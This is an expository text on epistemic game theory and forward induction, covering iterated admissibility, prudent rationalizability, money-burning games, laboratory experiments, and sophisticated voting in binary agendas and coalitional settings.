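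A player is rational here if their strategy is optimal under a lexicographic belief with full support. First-order assumption of rationality means that players assume the others are rational, and each higher order adds the assumption that the others are rational and satisfy the order below. Catonini and De Vito report that Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler proved that, for every m, the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility are exactly those consistent with rationality and mth-order assumption of rationality. As with strong belief, the result needs a type structure rich enough to contain all the relevant beliefs.

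In the outside-option game, these layers select the same strategies as the layers of strong belief. With one layer, for example, Bob assumes that Ann is rational, so he considers IT infinitely more likely than ID and chooses L.

### An impossibility, and a weaker belief

The theorem covers any finite number of layers. The condition of rationality and common assumption of rationality imposes all of them at once, and Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler found that, under certain conditions, no state of a complete type structure satisfies it.

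The problem arises because assumption applies to the opponents' types as well as to their strategies. In a complete structure, each further layer excludes some types that satisfied all the earlier ones. A player who assumes every layer must therefore treat the types excluded at each layer as infinitely less likely than those that remain, without ignoring any of them. This requires infinitely many levels of likelihood, but a lexicographic belief is a finite list and so has only finitely many.

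Iterated admissibility ends after finitely many rounds in a finite game, so finitely many layers are enough to reach the surviving strategies. The impossibility therefore does not directly affect the predictions, but it leaves those strategies without the kind of foundation that strong rationalizability has, in which a single state satisfies every layer of strong belief.

The impossibility arises if the type structure is complete and its types are continuous, meaning that similar types have similar beliefs. One way to avoid it is to weaken completeness, as *Forcing Iterated Admissibility in Strategic Belief Models* (2012) does. Under its weaker notion, the strategies that satisfy all the layers are again those that survive iterated admissibility. The proof uses forcing, a technique Paul Cohen invented to show that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of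 set theory.

Catonini and De Vito change the notion of belief instead. A player *cautiously believes* an event if every combination of the opponents' strategies that the event allows is infinitely more likely than the event being false. This condition applies only to the opponents' strategies, which affect the player's payoff, so the player need not give weight to every type that might play them. A finite game has only finitely many strategies to rank, so a finite list is long enough.

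In a terminal type structure, one that represents every possible hierarchy of lexicographic beliefs, iterated admissibility gives exactly the strategies consistent with cautious rationality and common cautious belief in it. Requiring caution only about Bob's strategies seems the more natural repair. Ann has a reason to guard against the possibility that Bob plays R, but no obvious reason to guard separately against each of the infinitely many states of mind in which he might do so.

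### Prudent rationalizability

These results treat the game as a table, but players in a game with stages form new beliefs during play. In 2021, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper defined a cautious version of strong rationalizability for such games, called *prudent rationalizability*. In each round, a surviving strategy must be optimal for some conditional probability system. At every information set that some of the opponents' surviving strategies reach, this system must give positive probability to all of those strategies and to no others.

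This definition requires a player's beliefs to give positive probability to exactly those opponents' strategies that remain. So when an opponent's strategy is deleted, the beliefs that justified a player's strategy in one round may no longer be allowed in the next, and new ones take their place. The definition therefore has to state separately that a deleted strategy never returns. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper left open whether one could define the same concept by narrowing a single set of beliefs, as one can for strong rationalizability.

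De Vito's *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* shows that a player can be almost certain of one strategy without ruling out another if probabilities can be infinitesimal. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Suppose ε is one, and Bob initially gives probability 1 − ε − ε² to O, ε to IT and ε² to ID in the outside-option game. After seeing In, he applies Bayes' rule and gives IT probability ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε), which is infinitely close to 1. He gives ID the rest, ε/(1 + ε). He is almost certain that Ann will play T but doesn't rule D out, and he chooses L.

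Bob's belief illustrates what De Vito calls *c-strong belief*. A player c-strongly believes an event if they cautiously believe it at the start and at every later point that does not contradict it. Bob c-strongly believes that Ann uses O or IT, because he considers both infinitely more likely than ID at the start and still considers IT infinitely more likely than ID after In.

Each round of De Vito's procedure requires c-strong belief in all the sets of strategies that survived earlier rounds, because belief in the last and smallest set does not guarantee belief in the larger ones. Suppose Bob assigns almost all the probability to IT, ε to ID and ε² to O. He cautiously believes that Ann will play IT, but not that she will play IT or O, because he considers O infinitely less likely than ID.

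De Vito proved that in every round this procedure leaves the same strategies as the definition by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper and as iterated admissibility with mixtures. The proof for iterated admissibility combines beliefs from different rounds. If s survives n rounds, then in each of them s is a best reply to an ordinary belief that gives positive probability to exactly the opponents' strategies left when that round began. The combined belief gives the belief from the last round a weight of 1, the one before it ε, the one before that ε², and so on, with the weights rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

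The strategy s is a best reply to every part of this sum, so it is a best reply to the whole. The opponents' strategies that survived longer are infinitely more likely than those deleted earlier, but all of them have positive probability. Bayes' rule therefore determines the later beliefs, and s remains optimal under them.

Conversely, suppose some strategy t weakly dominates s against the opponents' surviving strategies. Then t does better than s in at least one case that the player considers infinitely more likely than all the deleted strategies. Anything t might lose against the deleted strategies is too unlikely to matter, so s is not optimal.

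The theorem gives iterated admissibility an interpretation in terms of play over time. As under strong rationalizability, players attribute to their opponents the highest degree of sophistication that the observed moves allow. The only difference is that under iterated admissibility they have a stricter idea of what a sophisticated opponent would do.

In the game where O ties with ID against C, Bob has two possible explanations for Ann going in. If she plans T, she is cautious but thinks it quite likely that Bob will make the irrational choice R. If she plans D, she is certain that Bob will make the rational choice C, but she incautiously ignores the chance that he won't. Under strong rationalizability, Bob adopts the second explanation and plans C. Under prudent rationalizability, he adopts the first and plans L.

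De Vito describes this as giving caution priority over belief in rationality when a surprising move forces a choice between them. Neither priority is obviously correct. If Bob has good reason to think that Ann never takes a pointless risk, he should expect T. If he knows only that she maximises expected utility, D is the better explanation, because it does not require her to think him irrational. A full account of prudent rationalizability would state the priority of caution as an assumption about the players' beliefs. De Vito expects that this can be done with a type structure for beliefs with infinitesimals, and reports work in progress on it.

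### Players who are unaware of some moves

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed prudent rationalizability for games in which players may be unaware of some of the available moves. An unaware player has not thought of the move, which is different from giving it probability zero. Caution matters in these games because one player can make another aware of a move. Under strong rationalizability, a player may rationally point out an action that an opponent could use to do the player great harm, if the player is certain that the opponent won't take it. A prudent player gives the harmful action some probability unless an earlier round has ruled it out.

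Describing such games requires several trees. The fullest tree contains all the moves, and smaller ones leave out moves that some player has not thought of. When an unaware player moves, their information set may lie in a smaller tree.

Schipper, in work begun jointly with Martin Meier, illustrates this with two players, Rowena and Colin. They will choose simultaneously from three actions, B, S and M, but Colin has not thought of M. Rowena first decides whether to tell him about it. If she tells him, M is his only rational choice. If she says nothing, he believes that each of them can choose only B or S, and B is his only rational choice. Rowena foresees both reactions, and she does best by saying nothing and playing M herself.

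Suppose instead that Colin knows about M, but Rowena's first move can make it unavailable to him. If she does, both B and S remain possible for Colin, because he can take into account that Rowena may play M. So being unaware of a move leads to different predictions than being unable to make it.

The example also shows that a deletion in one tree can require deletions in another. Colin's choice of S is irrational in the small tree, the only one he knows when Rowena keeps silent. Rowena knows that this is how he will see the situation, so we must also delete every plan of his in the full tree that includes this choice. Schipper proves that with this extra rule, conditional strict dominance gives the strongly rationalizable strategies, and conditional weak dominance gives the prudently rationalizable ones.

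In ordinary games with perfect recall, testing for weak dominance at each information set deletes the same strategies in every round as testing the full table, as Brandenburger and Friedenberg showed in 2011.

With unawareness, iterated admissibility loses this independence from the tree. Schipper points out that a cautious player can consider all the opponents' strategies possible only if he is aware of them all. In the first round, Colin should allow for B and S from Rowena if she has said nothing, and for M as well if she has told him about it. The strategies he must consider therefore depend on his information set, which a table has to record. Schipper defines a version of iterated admissibility that takes information sets into account and proves that it again gives the prudently rationalizable strategies.

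## Burning money and the laboratory evidence

In the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, Bob could infer Ann's plan because she had given up a safe payoff to play. A player without an outside option can send a similar signal by publicly destroying some of her own payoff. In 1992 Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel studied games that begin with this choice, called money-burning games. Forward induction in these games can give a player her favourite outcome just because she could have burned money, even though she burns none. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* lists them among the applications of iterated admissibility, and Guarino showed that ICBD can solve them when only rankings are known.

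### Burning in steps of 0.8

This example uses the Battle of the Sexes without the outside option. T and L give Ann 3 and Bob 1, D and R give Ann 1 and Bob 3, and the other two combinations give both players 0. Before they choose, Ann may burn 0, 0.8, 1.6 or any larger multiple of 0.8, and Bob sees how much she burns. Burning lowers Ann's payoff by that amount whatever happens next and does not affect Bob's. Ann's payoffs are then as follows.

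| Ann burns | T against L | T against R | D against L | D against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **0.8** | 2.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| **1.6** | 1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| **2.4** | 0.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| **3.2** | −0.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −2.2 |

Subgame perfection, the usual extension of backward induction to such games, predicts very little here. It allows Ann to burn nothing and end up with D and R, because Bob may plan to answer every amount with R. It also allows her to burn 0.8 or even 1.6, if Bob would answer that amount with L and every other amount with R.

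ICBD leaves a single outcome after five rounds.

| After round | Ann's remaining plans | Bob's replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | burn 0 or 0.8, then T or D; burn 1.6 or 2.4, then T | L or R after any amount |
| 2 | no change | L after 1.6 and 2.4 |
| 3 | burn 0, 0.8 or 1.6, then T | no change |
| 4 | no change | L after 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 |
| 5 | burn 0, then T | no change |

Burning nothing guarantees Ann at least 0. Burning 3.2 or more always leaves her below 0, as does burning 1.6 or 2.4 and then playing D, so ICBD deletes these plans in the first round.

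ICBD does not delete Ann's plan of burning 0.8 and playing D, although this can earn her at most 0.2. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob would respond to her burning 0.8 by playing R, but has no idea what he would do if she burned nothing. Without burning, either T or D might leave her with 0, so a very cautious Ann could prefer a certain 0.2. Burning 2.4 and playing T likewise survives, because she could be certain that it would earn her 0.6.

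In the second round, Bob knows that if Ann burns 1.6 or 2.4, she must be planning to play T, so he must answer with L. In the third round, Ann can therefore count on 1.4 if she burns 1.6 and plays T. D never gives her more than 1, even without burning, so ICBD deletes every remaining plan that includes D. It also deletes burning 2.4, which would leave her with 0.6.

If Ann burns nothing or 0.8, Bob can now infer that she plans to play T. She could have had 1.4 for certain, so she must be hoping for more, and only T could give it to her. In the fourth round, Bob therefore answers these amounts with L as well. In the fifth, Ann compares payoffs of 3, 2.2 and 1.4 and burns nothing. Bob may still plan either reply to a burn of 3.2 or more, because none of Ann's surviving plans burns that much.

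### Guarino's proposition

Guarino proved a general version of this result (Proposition 10). In the underlying game, Ann and Bob each move once, simultaneously. One pair of actions gives Ann an outcome she strictly prefers to all others, and Bob's action in that pair is his only best reply to hers. Before this game, Ann can burn any whole-number multiple of ε. If ε is small enough, ICBD leaves only the outcome in which Ann burns nothing and gets her favourite.

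In the proof, δ is the gap between Ann's favourite payoff and the most she can get from any other action. If the burning step is smaller than δ, Ann would rather burn one more step and get her favourite outcome than burn no more and get the best outcome of any other action. In the Battle of the Sexes, δ is 3 − 1 = 2, so a step of 0.8 is small enough.

Suppose instead that each step costs 2.5. If Ann burns one step and plays T, she gets at most 0.5. Bob would still respond to this burn with L, guaranteeing her 0.5, but she could earn 1 by playing D without burning, so she has no reason to rule that strategy out. ICBD then stops without a unique prediction.

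Guarino's proof works down from the largest amount that Ann might still burn. Suppose this is n steps, with n above zero. ICBD must at some point have deleted the plan of burning n + 1 steps and playing for her favourite outcome. Until then, Bob could still have answered this plan favourably, so some other plan must have guaranteed Ann at least her favourite payoff minus n + 1 steps. Because the steps are small, this is more than she could get by burning n steps and not playing for her favourite outcome.

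Bob therefore expects Ann to play for her favourite outcome after she burns n steps, and he replies in her favour. This makes burning n steps safe for Ann, and by the same argument she would not burn n − 1 steps and then choose another action. So Bob would also reply in her favour after n − 1 steps. Burning n − 1 steps is then better for Ann than burning n, so n cannot be the largest surviving amount.

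Makoto Shimoji proved a similar result for iterated conditional dominance in 2002. In Guarino's version, the players must still know how Ann ranks every combination of an ending and an amount burned. If the payoffs are money and she cares only about her own, this ranking follows from how much she is left with. Otherwise it is an additional assumption, because a ranking of the endings alone does not determine how much she would burn to get one ending instead of another.

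### A single chance to burn

The prediction depends on how much Ann could burn in total. A direct calculation shows that if she can burn either nothing or 0.8, ICBD deletes nothing.

Each of Ann's four plans can be supported by a belief about Bob. Not burning and playing T is best if Bob would answer with L. Not burning and playing D is best if he would answer everything with R. Burning and playing T is best if he would answer burning with L and not burning with R. If Bob is sure to answer burning with R but might answer not burning with either L or R, no other plan is always at least as good as burning and playing D. Bob can therefore expect T or D whether or not Ann burns, so none of his replies is eliminated.

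If the numbers are known utilities, iterated conditional dominance gives a different answer. If Ann burns nothing and plays T with probability 1/4 and D with probability 3/4, she expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 against L and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 against R. This mixture strictly dominates burning 0.8 and playing D, which earns at most 0.2.

The rest follows as before. Bob answers burning with L, so Ann can get 2.2 for certain by burning and playing T. She therefore no longer considers D, so Bob also answers not burning with L. Ann burns nothing and gets 3.

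Whether the cardinal argument works depends on Ann's attitude to risk. If the payoffs are dollars and her utility for positive amounts is their square root, the best mixture without burning guarantees her a utility of about 0.63, while $0.20 gives her about 0.45. Burning and then playing D would be irrational, so the argument still works. But if her utility is the fourth root, the guarantee is about 0.57 and $0.20 gives her about 0.67. She could then rationally burn and play D if she were certain that Bob would respond to burning with R and gave L a probability of about 0.43 if she did not burn. Iterated conditional dominance would delete nothing in that case either.

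The ordinal prediction holds again if Ann can also burn 1.6. Burning 1.6 and then playing D leaves her worse off than burning nothing, whatever Bob does. No attitude to risk can justify doing so, so Bob knows how to interpret that burn, and he can then work out how to interpret burning 0.8 or 0. A single burning option also restores the prediction under ICBD if the amount is at least 1 and less than 2. With known utilities, any single amount strictly between 0.25 and 2 is enough.

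### What people do with an outside option

The experimental evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. Even subjects who reach the outcome that forward induction predicts may do so for another reason. For example, both players might think that whoever moves first should get their way.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, let one player choose between a guaranteed payoff and playing a Battle of the Sexes. Without this option, players in both roles tried for their own favourite outcome about two-thirds of the time. Adding the option changed how people played, but the results gave only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect came from offering the option to only one player, which made that player's favourite outcome stand out and let both players coordinate on it without interpreting anyone's moves.

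Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, tried to separate these explanations by asking subjects for detailed reports of their reasoning in a Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of forward induction, and these were more strongly associated with the predicted behaviour than reports that appealed to the advantage of moving first. But first movers often failed to benefit from their position. They understood what entering could signal but doubted that the other player would understand it too. In ICBD, such a player completes the second round of reasoning but lacks the belief about Bob that the third requires.

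The clearest negative result comes from a game with a fair division. *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) reports on 13 sessions with 154 students at the University of Bonn in 1989 and 1990. Two players simultaneously chose whether to divide 12 points equally or give 9 to the first player and 3 to the second. If they chose differently, both got nothing. In each period, there was a 50% chance that the first player could avoid the bargaining by taking an outside option of 7 points, which left the second player with 4.

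If the players care only about their own points, ICBD solves the game with the option the same way it solved the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. A first player who entered to propose an equal split would give up 7 points for at most 6, so the first player enters only to claim 9, and the second player accepts 3.

Balkenborg and Nagel report that this outcome was "virtually not observed". The results agreed much better with a theory by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which selects the equal split as the solution of the bargaining game. A first player who expects an equal split takes the outside option, because it gives 7 rather than 6.

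This result counts against forward induction only if the players rank the outcomes by their own points. Suppose the first player likes the outcome with 9 and 3 points best but prefers an equal split to the outside option. Entering to propose an equal split is then rational, so the second player cannot tell from entry which outcome the first player is aiming for, and ICBD deletes nothing. Balkenborg and Nagel show that fairness theories fitted to earlier experiments also rule out the unequal outcome.

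Uncertainty alone could also explain the result. A first player who thinks both replies equally likely expects 4.5 points from entering and claiming 9, so a player maximising expected points takes the 7 instead. Balkenborg and Nagel think uncertainty is not enough, because forward induction has predicted behaviour well in symmetric games with no equal division, where the same uncertainty should have kept people out. They conclude that fairness also matters, though one fair equilibrium may require too many steps of reasoning for subjects to reach.

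### Entry by firms and games against a computer

Forward induction can favour the player who moves later. Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey proposed a model in which it favours a firm entering a market over the firm already there. The established firm can build capacity in advance, but can recover part of the cost if it later leaves. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2003) tested a game based on this model, but found that the established firm tended to keep the market. Subjects seemed to believe that the first mover had an advantage even without building capacity, and experience did not remove this belief. In later work on the same question, the same researchers nevertheless found strong evidence that forward induction influenced most participants.

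These findings are compatible because a person can draw conclusions from an opponent's moves and still give more weight to who moved first. Experimenters can separate these two influences more easily with a game in which they favour different players than with an outside-option game in which both favour the first mover.

*Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016), by Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge, had subjects play against a computer that often departed from backward induction at its first move. The subjects knew the computer was choosing optimally given some belief about what they would do. On the whole, they responded as if the computer was aiming for a larger prize than the one it had given up, as forward induction predicts. But most of their choices also had other explanations. For instance, subjects may have judged how risk averse the computer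 was in the rest of the game without considering what it had already given up. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge therefore did not consider their evidence conclusive.

### What people do when they can burn money

Forward induction requires harder reasoning when Ann can burn money than when she has an outside option. To understand why Ann benefits from not burning, Bob has to work out what burning would have meant and then what her not burning means. In the example with steps of 0.8, this takes until the fourth round.

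Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that subjects burned money only about 6% of the time. The first mover gained an advantage when subjects saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw it as a table of strategies. Forward induction did not explain this advantage. The first mover's preferred outcome appeared in much the same way in a control condition where the first mover chose between two identical games, so the choice couldn't signal anything.

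A later experiment in Wrocław with 96 students made the game easier to understand and found more evidence of signalling. Each player chose a large or a small set of figures, each worth money. The players did best if they chose different sets, but both preferred the large one. Subjects first practised this game, and in the main part the first mover could also burn one figure from their own payoff. In one version, the first mover's possible payoffs were 6, 4 and 3 figures without burning and 5, 3 and 2 with it.

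ICBD also solves this game. Burning and then choosing the small set gives the first mover at most 3, while not burning gives at least 3 with either set. If the first mover is certain that the other player will choose the large set whether or not money is burned, not burning and choosing the small set gives 4. Otherwise, not burning and choosing the large set is never worse than burning and choosing the small set, and is sometimes better. ICBD therefore deletes the plan of burning and choosing the small set, even though not burning sometimes gives the same payoff. After the remaining rounds, the first mover burns nothing and takes the large set, and the other player takes the small one.

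The experiment included a control treatment to separate signalling from the effect of moving first. First movers pressed one of two keys without knowing which would burn a figure, so the other player could not infer their intentions from whether a figure was burned.

First movers who could choose whether to burn money did so in 37.5% of the rounds. The players then reached the first mover's favourite outcome 38% of the time, compared with 12% when the first mover had not burned. Burning made first movers more likely to choose the large set and second movers less likely to, and both effects were much weaker in the control treatment. This is good evidence that people interpreted deliberate burning as a sign of what the first mover would do next.

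The experiment also recorded the eye movements of one subject in each group of six. When burning was deliberate, second movers looked in 62.5% of rounds at the option the first mover had rejected, compared with 14.1% when it was accidental. When those second movers looked and burning was deliberate, the first mover's favourite outcome occurred in 69% of cases after burning and in about 4% otherwise. These percentages come from few observations, but they suggest that second movers used the rejected option to interpret the first mover's choice.

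The evidence for the next step, in which not burning also becomes a signal, was much weaker. When the first mover did not burn, their favourite outcome occurred in 12% of rounds if the choice was deliberate and in 8% if it was accidental. Their least preferred outcome occurred in 50% of rounds after a deliberate decision not to burn, compared with about 41% in the practice game without a burning decision. Second movers may have taken not burning as a sign that the first mover would settle for the small set, which is the opposite of what ICBD predicts.

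This experiment therefore supports forward induction as an explanation of how people respond to burning, but not the full ICBD prediction. If everyone had completed all the rounds, nobody would have burned anything, and the first mover would have taken the large set.

### A test that does not measure risk attitudes

Guarino's test of sequential rationality requires the subjects' complete strategies and their rankings of the outcomes, but not their attitudes to risk. An experimenter could collect the strategies with the strategy method, which Selten introduced in 1967. Asking subjects for their rankings, instead of inferring them from the money at stake, would avoid the problem that fairness creates in Balkenborg and Nagel's game.

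Guarino compares this idea with Terri Kneeland's 2015 work, which used subjects' choices to infer how many layers of belief in rationality they held. A test based on ICBD could do something similar with the money-burning game. Suppose Ann can burn 0, 0.8 or 1.6, and each player knows both players' rankings. Ann states a plan, and Bob states his reply to each amount. ICBD then eliminates each of the following answers in a different round.

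| Stated plan or reply | Round in which ICBD deletes it |
|---|---|
| Ann burns 1.6 and plays D | 1 |
| Bob answers 1.6 with R | 2 |
| Ann burns 0 or 0.8 and plays D | 3 |
| Bob answers 0 or 0.8 with R | 4 |
| Ann burns 0.8 or 1.6 and plays T | 5 |

An answer that fails in the first round is irrational for any belief and any attitude to risk. An answer that fails in a later round shows only that the subject did not satisfy every layer of reasoning up to that round. For example, Bob may choose R after Ann burns 0.8 because he doubts that she understands what burning 1.6 would signal. If Ann could burn only 0.8, every answer would pass, so the test would be uninformative.

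If Bob believes that the first mover should get her way, he will answer every amount with L and pass the test without using forward induction. A control treatment with accidental burning would help distinguish this belief from forward induction, because Bob would have the same reason to give way but could not infer Ann's plan from what she burned.

Guarino presents this test as a possibility and reports no experiment that has carried it out. The laboratory results above are therefore evidence about forward induction in general, but they do not show whether complete strategies pass ICBD when the experimenter knows only the subjects' rankings.

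### Beliefs about moves that may never happen

The strategy method assumes that people state in advance what they would do later. In one comparison using two-person sequential games, subjects behaved no differently when they stated their replies beforehand than when they replied after seeing the other player's move. In theory, however, if Bob is certain that Ann will not burn, he may state either reply to burning, even if he would strictly prefer L after seeing her burn. The same difficulty arises in the outside-option game when he is certain of Out.

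Bets on what Ann will do face the same difficulty. Suppose an experimenter asks Bob at the start to bet on T or D, and the bet counts only if Ann burns 1.6. Bob assigns probability zero to her burning it, so both bets have an expected value of zero and his choice need not reveal his belief about what she would do afterward. Asking him only after Ann burns 1.6 would avoid this problem, but she may never do so.

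Guarino points to *structural rationality*, which Siniscalchi proposed in 2022, as a solution. It evaluates a whole strategy at the start of the game, but also considers small changes to the player's beliefs that make unexpected moves possible. A strategy is structurally rational if no single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every permitted change.

Suppose Bob would give T a probability of 0.9 after seeing Ann burn 1.6. We can change his initial belief so that he gives this burn a tiny probability ε and still gives T a probability of about 0.9 after it. At the start, a bet that pays one dollar on T is then worth about 0.9ε dollars, while the same bet on D is worth about 0.1ε. The bet on T is worth more however small ε is, so a structurally rational Bob chooses it. His choice reveals that he would think T more likely than D after this burn, even if Ann never burns anything.

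Siniscalchi proved that an experimenter can use bets of this kind at the start of a game to elicit a structurally rational player's beliefs at every information set. The player has an incentive to report them truthfully, even for points that play never reaches. This result also gives the strategy method a theoretical foundation. But it requires the additional assumption that subjects are structurally rational. Without that assumption, Bob might state R as his reply to a burn of 1.6 because he expected D, because he failed to reason about Ann's choice, or simply because he was sure the burn would never happen.

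## Voting in rounds and coalitions that look ahead

ICBD requires less information about preferences in voting than in money-burning games. Voters can usually rank three candidates, but few could say what gamble between their favorite and least favorite they would accept in place of the middle one. Theories of voting therefore often start from rankings alone, as ICBD does. Guarino applies ICBD to committees that vote in rounds, and to groups that can form coalitions to change the status quo.

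### Binary agendas

A group can choose among several alternatives by holding a sequence of two-way votes, which Osborne calls a binary agenda in *Sequential pairwise voting*. We can draw it as a tree in which each point has a set of alternatives that can still win, starting with all of them. Each vote leads to one of two further points, and every alternative that could win before the vote can still win at one or both of them.

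In Guarino's version, the members vote one after another in a fixed order, everyone sees the earlier votes, and the majority decides. The number of voters is odd, and no voter is indifferent between two alternatives. The agenda is then a game of perfect information.

For example, Ann, Bob and Carol, who vote in that order, rank three alternatives as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
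| **Ann** | x | y | z |
| **Bob** | y | z | x |
| **Carol** | z | x | y |

Their preferences form a majority cycle. Ann and Carol prefer x to y, Ann and Bob prefer y to z, and Bob and Carol prefer z to x. The committee votes first between x and y, then between the winner and z.

If everyone votes sincerely, meaning for whichever alternative on the ballot they prefer, x beats y and then loses to z, Ann's worst alternative.

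Backward induction starts with the second vote. In that vote, z would beat x but lose to y, so the first vote is effectively a choice between z and y. Ann and Bob prefer y. Ann votes for y even though x is her first choice, because x would lose to z. Bob also votes for y, so y wins the first vote and then beats z. Carol votes for x in the first vote, which is her sincere choice and her only way to help z.

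Under ICBD, y also wins. The procedure needs six rounds, one for each vote, and works from the last vote to the first. Each round deletes the plans that include one of the following choices.

| Round | Choice deleted |
|---|---|
| 1 | In the second vote, Carol breaks a tie against z |
| 2 | In the second vote, Bob supports x after Ann has supported x, or z after Ann has supported y |
| 3 | In the second vote, Ann supports z against y |
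| 4 | In the first vote, Carol breaks a tie in favour of y |
| 5 | In the first vote, Bob supports x after Ann has supported y |
| 6 | In the first vote, Ann supports x |

Round 5, for instance, must come after round 4, because until round 4 is complete, Bob could vote for x believing that Carol would break the tie in favour of y anyway.

The order of the votes determines the winner. By the same reasoning, z would win if the group voted first between y and z and then between the winner and x, and x would win if it voted first between z and x and then between the winner and y. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three elected. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, compare this procedure, called the amendment procedure, with the successive procedure, in which the group accepts or rejects one alternative at a time. They find that the successive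 procedure is at least as open to manipulation for any preferences, whatever majority the rules require.

Ann can vote this way only because she knows how Bob and Carol rank the alternatives. Kleiner and Moldovanu's *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting* studies voters who don't know each other's preferences. In their model the alternatives lie on a line, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Majority cycles like the one above can't arise with such preferences. If the agenda works from the extremes towards the middle, sincere voting is an equilibrium whatever the voters believe about each other.

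### Sophisticated voting

Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969) was one of the first works to treat voting as a game between individuals. Farquharson defined *sophisticated voting* as the strategies that survive iterated admissibility in the voting game. Later authors, including Hervé Moulin, related sophisticated voting to backward induction.

In a binary agenda with sequential majority voting and no indifference, ICBD leaves only the backward induction outcome (Guarino, Proposition 8). Voters who reason by forward induction, treating each other's earlier votes as rational choices and drawing conclusions from them, therefore elect the same alternative as sophisticated voters.

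The proposition relies on a result that Guarino takes from Hummel (2005), *Iterative Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Binary Voting Agendas*. When no voter is indifferent between two alternatives, these agendas satisfy the Marx-Swinkels condition, under which a player who is indifferent between two of their own plans can't affect anyone else by switching between them. The condition holds because Ann can be indifferent to such a switch only if the same alternative still wins. Every order of deleting weakly dominated strategies therefore leads to the same winning alternative.

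The order of deletion can still affect how people vote. In one of Hummel's examples, three voters choose between a and b, and all prefer a. Suppose we first delete only the plans in which the second or third voter would choose b after the first voter has chosen b. A first vote for b now guarantees that a wins, because both of the others will respond with a. After a first vote for a, both might still choose b. The first voter's sincere vote for a is therefore weakly dominated, so we can delete it, but the group still elects a.

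### Votes that change nothing

Guarino says that Proposition 8 follows immediately from Hummel's result and the ordinal version of Battigalli's theorem. Under that theorem, ICBD selects the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information without relevant ties, but voting produces many relevant ties. For example, once Ann and Bob have both voted for y, Carol's vote can't change the result. Her two possible votes lead to different histories, but she is indifferent between them because the same alternatives win.

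Guarino deals with this by treating the alternatives as the outcomes of the game. All histories that end with y elected then count as one outcome, and no voter is indifferent between different outcomes. This satisfies the Marx-Swinkels condition, but it is not enough for Guarino's proof of the theorem.

The proof uses a lemma that ICBD deletes exactly the weakly dominated strategies in each round. To prove it, Guarino assumes that if two plans involve different choices at some point, the player is never indifferent between the outcomes that follow. This assumption can fail in voting, where the same alternative may win whichever way someone votes.

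Hummel's example with three voters who all prefer a shows that the lemma itself fails here. The second voter can plan to vote for b if the first voter chooses a, and for a if the first voter chooses b. Always voting for a weakly dominates this plan, because after a first vote for a, a second vote for a makes a the winner, while a vote for b leaves the decision to the third voter. ICBD still keeps the plan, because a second voter who is certain that the third will choose a expects the same result from either vote. ICBD then deletes the third voter's plans to break a tie in favour of b, so the second voter never has a reason to prefer one vote to the other.

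The published argument for Proposition 8 is therefore incomplete, but its conclusion is correct. When ICBD stops, only one alternative can still win, for the same reason that only one outcome survives in games without relevant ties. At a last vote that could still decide between two alternatives, the voter prefers one of them, so ICBD would have deleted any plan that leads to the other.

Every cell of the remaining table then contains the same alternative, so no remaining strategy is weakly dominated. Each strategy that ICBD deleted was weakly dominated at the time. ICBD is therefore a complete order of deletion that the Marx-Swinkels theorem covers, so it must elect the same alternative as backward induction.

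Proposition 8 needs the assumption that no voter is indifferent. In another of Hummel's examples, a committee first accepts or rejects c, and if it rejects c, it chooses between a and b. Ann is indifferent among all three. Bob likes c best and is indifferent between a and b. Carol prefers a to c and c to b. Ann and Carol might reject c, Carol because she hopes for a, and Ann and Bob might then choose b. Backward induction never elects b, because Carol would foresee b winning and accept c. But no order of deleting weakly dominated strategies removes these strategies, so ICBD doesn't remove them either. Carol's hope for a turns out to be wrong, but it is rational because Ann and Bob are both indifferent between a and b.

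### Coalitions that can move the status quo

Many group decisions have no fixed agenda. Firms may merge and then split up, or parties may form a government and later bring it down. In 1994, Michael Chwe proposed a general description of such situations, called a *social environment*. It consists of a set of individuals, a set of outcomes, each individual's ranking of the outcomes, and a list of the moves each coalition can make. If a coalition S can move from o to o′, it can replace o with o′ as the status quo. Another coalition may then move on from o′, so the members of S have to look ahead.

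Chwe's solution, the *largest consistent set*, uses indirect dominance. One outcome indirectly dominates another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first, and every coalition that moves strictly prefers the final outcome to the one it moves from. A set of outcomes is consistent if it contains exactly those outcomes from which every possible deviation is deterred. A deviation is deterred if it might end at an outcome in the set that some member of the deviating coalition does not strictly prefer to the original one. The deviation might end at the outcome it first leads to, or at an outcome that indirectly dominates that one.

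Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2004), in *Rationalizability for Social Environments*, argue that the largest consistent set sometimes includes too much and sometimes too little. They propose *social rationalizability*, which turns the environment into a game with stages. At each stage, all individuals simultaneously say which of their coalitions' available moves they agree to and which they block. A move can go ahead only if every member of the coalition agrees. If several moves have full agreement, a dummy player who is indifferent to everything chooses among them by ranking all the available moves. The game ends when no move has full agreement, or after a fixed number of stages. They solve this game with a form of strong rationalizability and keep the outcomes that remain possible for arbitrarily large limits on the number of stages.

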